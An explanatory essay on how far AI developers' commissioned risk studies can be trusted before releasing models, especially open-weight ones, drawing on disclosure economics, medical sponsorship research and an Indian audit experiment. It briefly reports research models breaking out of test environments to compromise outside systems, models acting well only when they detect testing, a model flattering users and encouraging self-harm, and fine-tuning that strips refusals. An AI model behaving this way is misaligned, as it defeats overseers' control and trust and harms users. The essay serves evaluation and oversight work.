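# Can risk studies commissioned by an AI developer be trusted as evidence for releasing a model?

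## Release in stages and the studies commissioned between them

Before releasing a new model, an AI company often commissions a study of the harm the model could do, either from its own staff or from invited researchers at universities and testing firms. If the results are reassuring, the company cites them when explaining why it released the model. But the company has usually also decided what questions the researchers would study, how much of the model they could see and what they could publish. That makes it hard to know how far anyone outside the company should rely on the findings, which matters most when a release can't be undone.

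### Why published weights stay published

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model answers a question. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer then sees the requests and can block some of them or switch the model off. Or it can publish the file, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. This is called an open-weight release.

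*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If testers found a comparable fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

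Publishing a model also removes most of the protection around it. A filter on the company's servers can't screen requests to a copy on somebody else's machine. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps a little longer, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful examples in further training can undo it. Few people have the skill and hardware to do this to the largest models, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everybody else.

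A risk study done before an open-weight release therefore has to estimate what a skilled, well-funded outsider could make of the model, which may be much more dangerous than the model as shipped. It is also the last chance to stop that release if the findings are bad. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set their danger thresholds (the capability levels at which they add safeguards or hold a model back) lower for open weights than for a hosted model.

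There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can check the developer's claims, hospitals can run a model without sending patient data anywhere, and people defending computer networks get the same tools as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one approach, which is to weigh these benefits against only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology.

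### Releasing a little at a time

Staged release is meant to let a developer learn about some of a model's risks before taking on all of them. The developer releases something limited, watches how people use it, and studies the dangers before deciding on the next step. Each step can be a larger model, as with GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI published the smaller versions while four outside research groups studied the full one. Each step can also be wider access to a single model.

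The Chinese company Z.ai recently released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Cornelißen (2026) reported that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning a known flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Selected security partners got the model first, other users followed, and Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice, but their framework is a joint work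 of Concordia AI and Z.ai, so the praise comes partly from the company that made the release. Fourteen days is also a short time for partners to find a serious problem and for the developer to act on it.

The framework does give a clear picture of how a study is supposed to connect to a decision. A developer sorts the model into one of three zones:

- In the green zone the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have deliberately stripped of safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights.
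- In the yellow zone the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, or offers the model through an API while it makes up its mind.
- In the red zone it suspends the release.

All of this depends on someone measuring the risk well enough to pick the right zone.

Staged release has limits that care cannot remove. What a developer learns from a stage depends on who takes part, and vetted partners are by design the people least likely to misuse the model. A smaller model may also lack the ability that makes the larger one dangerous. Even if each step looks fine, small additions to risk can build up over successive releases, a point Tse and colleagues make about open models in general.

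Staged release also seems to be uncommon. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten open-weight model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. None of the ten mentioned staged deployment, including Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5, and only the gpt-oss documents covered tests of what deliberate tampering could bring out. Developers may do more than they write down, but the typical open-weight release that year came without a published account of the kind of study discussed here. That is worth remembering before criticising the developers who did commission one.

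### First, second and third parties

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) classify risk evaluations by who does them. Developers do first-party evaluations of their own models, contractors do second-party evaluations, and people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer do third-party evaluations. They value third-party evaluation for its independence and for the number and variety of people willing to do it.

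Companies use "third party" more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies it to outside assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements and are offered payment, and whose publications the company reviews and approves. Under the California definition these assessors are second parties, even if they decline the payment, because they still have a contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also counts open-ended testing by a company's internal assessors as third-party assessment, provided they are sufficiently independent of the team whose work they check. This usage need not be deceitful, and OpenAI printed excerpts from its contracts in the same post. But "third-party tested" in a launch announcement may refer to testers who are under contract to the company or work inside it.

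Before a model is released, only the developer has it, so anyone else needs the developer's agreement to test it. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a study that fully meets the California definition of third-party, but by then the developer has already decided to publish. Strictly independent studies therefore mostly come in time only for the next model's release. Commissioned studies fill the gap before release, and almost by definition they are first-party or second-party.

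### Why developers ask, and what they want to know

Developers commission outside studies partly because they lack some of the expertise needed. An AI company may employ few virologists or professional hackers, and some of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Outside testers also depend on the companies. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note that AI companies hold much of the skill and data needed to build good tests. They add that if a model will be released openly, test designers need access as deep as future misusers will have, because misusers will be able to retrain the model.

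Developers also commission studies because an unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a contract with a confidentiality clause lets them show it to outsiders early. Accepting the commission is often the only way for an evaluator to get that access.

Reputation is another reason to commission studies. OpenAI says it hopes outside testing will foster trust in its evaluations. This is a respectable motive, but it is also the one that should make readers careful, because a study commissioned to win trust succeeds only if its results are reassuring. Thurnherr and colleagues see the same pressure toward reassuring results on outside evaluators who depend on the developer for repeat work.

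Legal duty was a weaker reason in June 2025, when the California Report appeared. Legislators in Illinois and New York were then considering bills that included annual third-party audits, and the EU's AI Act required developers to disclose how they reduce risk. Bommasani and colleagues also point to a legal incentive, since a company that can show verified good practice may face less liability if sued.

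The Frontier Model Forum describes two decisions that these studies help a company make. The company first asks whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company asks whether its own safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. Outside assessors can inform either decision by running their own tests, checking the company's tests, or contributing knowledge the company lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had subject experts try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request. The experts scored how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI included the scores in its deployment assessment. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the worst-case experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the method.

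When a model's weights are open, the question about safeguards matters much less, because the safeguards a company applies on its own servers don't apply to downloaded copies. The case for release then depends almost entirely on the finding about capability.

### Five powers over a study

A developer that commissions a study may hold up to five powers over it:

1. choosing the evaluator and paying for the work;
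2. setting the question;
3. granting access to the model, and the time to use it;
4. fixing the threshold that separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one;
5. controlling what the evaluator publishes, and when.

Developers do not always make full use of these. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result and that outside laboratories use their own methods in the open-ended studies. But it keeps the right to approve publications, and by default it provides the version of the model it plans to release, with deeper access where it judges that a study needs it.

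An invented example shows how each power can change a result even when everyone involved is honest. A company wants to publish the weights of a new model in two months, but worries that the model could help untrained people break into hospital networks. Suppose that 10 out of a hundred novices would get in if they had two weeks, a practice network and a search engine, and that 40 would get in if they also had a copy of the model with its refusals trained away and good tools attached. Nobody has measured either number yet.

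The company chooses between two competent testing firms and hires the one that always uses standard software and never builds its own tools. With that firm's set-up, 25 novices succeed. The firm has done what it always does. (The effort that goes into bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.)

The company can instead ask how much the new model adds to the best one people can already download. Novices score 30 with that older model and 40 with the new one, so the study reports a rise of 10 points, where a comparison with the search engine would have shown a rise of 30. This marginal-risk question may well be the right one, but a company that relied on it would also approve a long series of releases, each raising novices' scores by another 10 points.

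The evaluator's access to the model can change the result more than either of these factors. Suppose an evaluator tests the hosted version for three days, with its refusals intact, and 14 novices succeed. That figure is accurate for the hosted version, but the company is about to publish the weights, and users could then remove the refusals.

If the study does find 40, the company can still set the threshold after seeing the result. It had promised to hold the model back if it gave novices "substantial" help, and it now decides that "substantial" means more than half of them getting in.

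Publication is the last stage. Suppose the evaluator tested a hospital, a bank and a water company, and only the hospital result was alarming. The developer asks for that result to be removed, correctly arguing that the details could help attackers. Readers then see two reassuring results and don't know there was a third.

Nobody falsified anything in these cases, but the damage differs from case to case. A reader with the full report can apply a stricter threshold to the 40, or notice that the comparison was with an older model. But they cannot get from 14 to 40, because nobody ran that experiment, and they cannot tell that a hospital was left out if the report never mentions it.

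It is more useful to ask which of the five powers destroy a study's value as evidence, and which only reduce it, than to ask whether commissioned studies are biased. If the value is destroyed, an outsider can learn nothing from a favourable result about whether the model is safe to release. If it is only reduced, a reader who knows the terms can allow for the reduction.

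## When a study by an interested party is still evidence

To allow for the terms of a study, a reader needs to judge its credibility, which here means how much its result should change the views of someone who knows how the study came about. Honest people can produce a study with very little credibility, like the three-day test of the hosted model in the hospital example.

To judge how credible a result is, a reader can compare how likely they would be to see it if the model were safe and if it were dangerous. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If a reassuring result is nine times as likely to reach the reader from a safe model as from a dangerous one, it is strong evidence of safety. If it is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called such a result neutral. He also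 proved that one result is better news than another for every reader who isn't already certain, whatever they believed beforehand, exactly when its ratio is more favourable.

### One pass, and one pass out of three

Suppose a reader thinks, before any testing, that there is a 20% chance a model is dangerous. The available test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would pass 40 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones, so 40 of the 760 models that pass, or 5.3%, would be dangerous. A safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one (90% against 20%), so a pass raises the odds that the model is safe from 4:1 to 18:1.

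The study supplies only the factor of 4.5. A reader who started at 50% instead of 20% would end at about 18% after the same pass. The two readers can still disagree about the model while agreeing that the pass should divide their odds by 4.5.

The 5.3% figure holds if the developer ran only one study and would certainly have published a pass. Whether it would have hidden a failure makes no difference, because a dangerous model still yields a published pass only 20% of the time. Hiding failures matters when the developer can run the study again.

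If the developer commissions three studies with independent errors and publishes a single pass, the strength of that evidence depends on how often a model would pass at least one of the three. A dangerous model fails all three 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it passes at least one 48.8% of the time. A safe model passes at least one 99.9% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 10.9%, about twice what it would be if the developer had commissioned only one study, though the published report could be identical. With ten studies and one pass published, the chance would be 18.2%, barely below the original 20%.

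If the developer shows all three results and all are passes, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.3%, because only 0.8% of dangerous models pass all three studies. That figure depends heavily on the studies' errors being independent. If three firms use the same weak tools, a dangerous model that passes one study will pass the others, and three passes may be no stronger evidence than one.

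The last case is a single study with a narrower scope. For example, the developer asks about only one kind of attack, and the test now catches 30% of dangerous models.

| What the reader sees | Dangerous models with this result (of 200) | Safe models with this result (of 800) | Chance the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, a pass | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Three studies, one pass shown | 97.6 | 799.2 | 10.9% |
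| Three studies, three passes shown | 1.6 | 583.2 | 0.3% |
| One narrowed study, a pass | 140 | 720 | 16.3% |

Narrowing the scope does more damage here than hiding two studies, but a careful reader is more likely to notice it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what the developer claims, what the test covered, and whether the two match, which anyone with the full report can do. The catch rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the developer's interest. Apollo Research (2026), a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model able to tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

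Publishing one pass out of three is selective reporting, which means publishing some studies, analyses or results and not others depending on what they show. Researchers in other fields call it the file-drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI tests, uses the same term and includes a question about whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model and left the results out. This question matters particularly for AI because a developer can often rerun an automated test on each new version within days, whereas a second clinical trial takes years, so the developer may have many results to choose from.

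### "The developer has an interest, so the study is worthless"

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains a blunt version of this objection. Its author, who works with the campaign group ControlAI, holds that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies despite claiming to be, and describes them as subordinates who rely on the companies for access. People usually leave the rest of the argument unstated. Written out, it needs five steps:

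1. The developer gains if the study finds the model safe enough to release.
2. The developer controls enough of the study to affect what it finds or what readers see.
3. A party that gains from a result, and has such control, will use it to get that result.
4. So a favourable result would have appeared whether or not the model was dangerous.
5. A result that would have appeared either way tells the reader nothing.

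The final step is correct, since it describes a likelihood ratio of 1. The claim about gain is mostly right, but a high score on a dangerous ability can also be an advertisement. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores, it gave a reason for caution and also showed customers that it had a much stronger model. The claim about control is true to different degrees in different contracts.

The argument fails because a developer can use its control to bias a study heavily without being able to guarantee a pass. In the table, even the narrowed test flags 30% of dangerous models, so a pass is still some evidence of safety. It would be no evidence only if dangerous models passed as often as safe ones. That could happen if the developer commissioned studies until one passed, or tested only for something no current model can do. But someone has to show that it did happen, and the developer's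 interest in the result isn't enough to show that.

A repaired version of the argument is that, because the developer has an interest in the result and some control over the study, a favourable result is weaker evidence than the same result from someone with neither. How much weaker depends on how often the whole process would have passed a dangerous model. A reader who cannot estimate that should stay close to their initial view. In the example, they know only that the answer lies between 5.3% and 20%.

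This is still a serious complaint, but it is now about missing information, which a developer can do something about. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, disagrees with the LessWrong essay and argues that policymakers are far better off with imperfect evaluations than with no evidence. Yet he too complains that many companies publish too little for anyone to tell what they evaluated. Publishing more would not answer the essay's further charge that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. If a company may release a model unless somebody proves it dangerous, even a pass that is nearly worthless as evidence is enough for the company to go ahead.

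An interest also makes some results easier to believe. Had the test in the example flagged the model, the chance that it was dangerous would have risen to two in three (160 dangerous models against 80 safe ones). If the developer hid half of its bad results, regardless of whether the models were dangerous, both numbers would halve and the chance would still be two in three. A bad result that a developer does publish is therefore as strong as evidence as it would be if the developer hid nothing.

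In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credited the companies for reporting this but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened. The disclosures give readers good reason to believe that at least this much went wrong, but much less reason to believe that nothing else did.

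### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed what a buyer should infer when a seller leaves things out. In his example, the seller has a box of apples. The buyer can see that the box holds at most 100 and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Any vagueness lowers the price, so the seller states the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, the seller with most to gain from misleading people.

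Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a model where a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that any missing data is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by showing everything.

This changes how a reader should treat one published pass out of three studies. The 10.9% figure is right for a developer that always publishes exactly one pass if it has any. But a developer with three passes would gain by publishing all of them. A developer with two would publish both, and the reader would infer that the third study was a flag and put the chance of danger at 9.0%. So if a developer publishes one pass and the reader knows about three studies, the developer probably has only one pass. A dangerous model produces exactly one pass and two flags 38.4% of the time and a safe model 2.7% of the time, so the chance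 of danger is 78%. The same published pass can therefore imply a 5.3%, 10.9% or 78% chance of danger, depending on what the reader knows about the other studies and the developer's habits.

### Whether a model release meets the conditions

Grossman and Milgrom state that their results require the buyer to know that the seller has the information, and statements to be true and easy to make and check. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. He suggested modeling concealment by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but did not explore that case. It is the usual case in AI, because outsiders seldom know how many studies a developer ran.

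This uncertainty matters a lot in the example of a single study whose failures the developer would hide. If the reader is certain the study took place, silence means it flagged the model, and the chance of danger is two in three. If the reader thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran any study, silence might mean there was nothing to report, and the chance of danger rises from 20% to just 29%, which a developer can accept. Companies do not always promise to remove the uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework contained no commitment to publish evaluation reports on the models it deploys. The developer aimed to inform governments in serious cases, at its own discretion.

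*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside a company, considers several levels of disclosure. At one level, the public learns that a review took place but not what it found. The proposal acknowledges that this gives outsiders no way to judge whether the developer fixed anything. By Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning, it is still a modest remedy worth having, because readers who know a review exists can count the missing findings against the developer.

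Checking the results is harder. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares an AI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check independently, with disclosures that models had hacked outside companies during tests. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, uses "verification asymmetry" for the widening gap between what systems can do and what people can check. The results of most risk studies are hard for others to check independently.

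Open weights narrow the gap. After release, anyone with the hardware can retrain the model and see whether it is as harmless as the developer reported, which is impossible with a model on a company's servers. Grossman's argument requires only that the buyer can check after the sale. But unlike the box in his example, published weights cannot be returned. People with access to the model also can't tell from it how many studies preceded its release.

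A company may also omit details for innocent reasons, such as keeping them from attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes another such case, in which a developer is reluctant to release stress-test results because they point to weak safeguards. Readers see the same gap in both cases and cannot fairly assume the worst, though each good excuse for leaving something out makes the others easier to use.

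Milgrom also worked through a version in which the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable few, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Perhaps readers should treat a launch announcement with four reassuring results the same way, but I doubt many do.

The theory fits model releases worst on the question of who decides, which neither economist had reason to discuss. In their theory the buyer decides, so suspicion costs the seller money. With a model release, the developer usually decides, and the people at risk may never have been its customers. A hospital can distrust a study completely without delaying the release of the weights. Suspicion puts pressure on the developer only when it comes from someone whose approval or money the developer wants, such as a regulator or a large customer.

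### Choosing the test instead of hiding the result

A developer that hides nothing can still choose the test, and *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much that choice can help. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge will convict only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome. A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The investigation that produces the most convictions implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is still right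 to convict on this evidence, because exactly half of the defendants it implicates are guilty.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a large customer will adopt a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is 10% or less. A perfect test would pass only the 800 safe models. The developer can get more models adopted with a test that also passes 89 of the dangerous ones, because 89 of 889 is about 10%. The customer gets an accurate risk figure and has no grounds to call the developer dishonest, but nearly half of the dangerous models get through. If the customer insisted on 1%, the developer could let only about 8 through, so its test would have to catch 96% of the dangerous models. A more demanding reader therefore gets a better study, even from a developer that does only as much as it must.

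Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience sees which test the sender chose and that the sender cannot distort the result. The second assumption can be relaxed somewhat. Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work, reports that the outcome is the same if the sender can withhold results, as long as it chose the test publicly and anything it reveals is verifiable. It therefore matters a great deal that readers know the test's design. Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest real example is medicine, where major journals consider a randomised trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. AI developers can also pre-register their tests, but readers commonly learn a test's design and its result from the same document, on launch day.

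The theory also assumes that the reader understands the sender's strategy and updates their beliefs correctly. Little (2023) makes the same assumption throughout an overview of formal models of persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that both sides start with the same estimate of the danger, which a developer and its critics rarely do.

Their paper includes a case closer to a commissioned study, in which a lobbyist pays for research to influence a politician. Under the preferences they assume, the lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none. They note, however, that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that where such studies benefit the sponsor, the audience may not be fully rational, the sponsor may be unable to commit to leaving the results unaltered, or the sponsor's goals may differ from those in the model. The first two explanations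 are plausible for AI releases.

### What pushes a developer towards honest results

A developer needs accurate results for its own use. If its model helps criminals break into hospitals, the company may face lawsuits, new regulation and angry customers, so it has some reason to find out first. In the lobbying example, the lobbyist orders the fully revealing study when his preferred policy depends more on the truth than on a fixed goal. A company that would cancel a release over a bad result is in roughly that position, though a release is closer to the judge's yes-or-no decision, where a partly revealing study does benefit whoever commissions it. The pressure to be accurate is strongest for the study managers read and much weaker for the version the company publishes. Outsiders can look for signs that a company gave something up because of a result. Z.ai's two-week delay was such a sign,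 though the company gave up little.

Liability could do more to make a developer's claims credible. Grossman argued that a seller can offer a warranty when buyers cannot check its claims. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will infer that a maker offering less than full cover has a worse car. Similarly, an AI developer could accept the cost of harm done with its model. However, Grossman's reasoning assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product, and the chance of an attack depends largely on attackers. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to one model, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Common open-source licences disclaim warranties altogether, and because nearly everyone uses them, a disclaimer doesn't indicate which models are worse.

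The law can also discourage testing, because a study that finds danger leaves a record that the company knew about it. Companies signed commitments at the White House in September 2026, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but these are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why concern for reputation might lead sellers to keep quality high without a court to make them. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises the argument in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, the future price is far enough above cost that cheating isn't worth losing the business. This works only if customers find out about the cheating. Open weights help because outsiders can contradict a false capability claim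 soon after release, but they help less against a weak study. If outsiders later get far more out of a model than the developer's testers did, the developer can say that techniques improved, and that may be true.

Staff, unlike everyone else, know what the company didn't publish. To conceal two failed studies, the company has to rely on the silence of everyone who ran them, read them or attended the meeting where managers decided to leave them out. That should make outright suppression riskier in a large company than in a small one. The risk of a leak does little to prevent narrow questions or lazy tests, which staff may not think worth revealing. Outside evaluators could expose these flaws, but their contracts may not let them.

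## Who pays the evaluator, and what payment does to findings

The company whose model is being tested usually commissions the evaluator and pays any fee. Medical researchers have studied for decades whether such money changes findings, by comparing trials funded by drug companies with trials funded by universities, charities and governments. But those trials also differ in ways other than who paid. An experiment that economists ran on factory auditors in India gives the clearest evidence of what happens when auditors' terms change.

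### Trials that the manufacturer paid for

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. For the 2017 edition, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Their pooled ratios show how much more often the sponsored studies reached a given result.

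| Outcome | Papers | Ratio, sponsored to other | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies concluded in favour of a product, about 67 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The harms figure would be the most relevant to AI risk studies, which are studies of harm, but it is nearly useless because it rests on four papers of very low quality. Its interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report favourable results on harms anywhere from a third less often than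 other studies to nearly three times as often.

A ratio of 1.27 can still make a pass much weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a single honest test passed 760, of which 40 were dangerous. If developer-funded studies passed models 1.27 times as often, 965 would pass. Only 800 of the models are safe, so at least 165 of those 965 would be dangerous. A model that passed would have at least a 17% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.3% after the honest test and 20% with no test. Nobody has measured such a ratio for AI, and the effect would be smaller in a field where honest tests seldom produce reassuring results.

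The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they allocated patients, followed them up or reported the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored trials more often did well on blinding (hiding who is getting which treatment). The reviewers concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the gap. According to Medical Xpress (2017), they suggested that sponsors could influence the framing of the question, the design, conduct and analysis, the choice of results to publish, and the "spin" in the conclusions. Competent execution is therefore little reassurance about a developer's risk study, and readers should rely more on its figures than on its summary.

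Some of the gap may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials in which different funders tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog reports that Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with different funding. Three trials are too few to settle anything about Effexor, but Oostrom's analysis began with 509 published trials. She found that publication bias accounted for an important part of the difference and added that pre-registration may overcome it.

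An older review in the *BMJ*, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found that the odds of a result favouring the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in sponsored studies. Odds ratios look bigger than ratios of frequencies. If half of independent studies favoured the drug, a ratio of 4.05 would mean that 80% of sponsored studies did. The review's explanations were publication bias and the choice of comparator, since a new drug looks better beside a weak rival. A developer studying risk would gain from the opposite choice, as in the hospital example, where comparison with a strong older model made the new one look less dangerous.

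The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found an association with positive results and six did not, including the only two that had searched for trials systematically. Research on soft drinks, milk and juice looks much worse. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications that found the odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the maker of the drink had paid. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

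Sponsorship is a good reason to discount a finding, but how much to discount it varies a lot by field. In medicine, it is hard to show what would have happened if the same researchers had worked under different terms.

### Factories that stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what leaves the chimneys and drains, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board.

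The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. Yet auditors, factories and regulators all agreed in private that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

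Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
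2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

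Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

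The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported a suspicious number of particulate readings just under the limit (39%, compared with 14% in the repeat readings).

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each system and found that readings from factories under the new terms were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. So the new terms did more than attract better auditors. They changed how the same firms reported, by changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

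Factories under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, though a few very dirty factories in that group account for part of the difference. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's habits explain this well, because accurate reports made factories cleaner where it was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, and in less than 10% where they were under one and a half times the limit.

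Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new scheme got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors would take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it, and checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still won customers. Assigning auditors to factories would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

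The 29% figure doesn't carry over to AI. Pollution has a legal limit and an agreed way to measure it, and a second team can repeat a reading ten days later. AI risk tests mostly have none of these. AI evaluators also tend to publish their methods and want a reputation for finding danger, while many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have been selling only the paperwork. The Gujarat case is still relevant to AI because written safeguards, including rotation and the threat of losing a licence, did little while the audited company still chose and paid the auditor.

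### How AI evaluators are paid

AI evaluators have responded to this problem differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, pooled philanthropic funds, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, with a small contract from the European AI Office.

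METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Medicine would count this as a kind of funding, since *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, lists free drugs, equipment and services as indirect financial support. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. It also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

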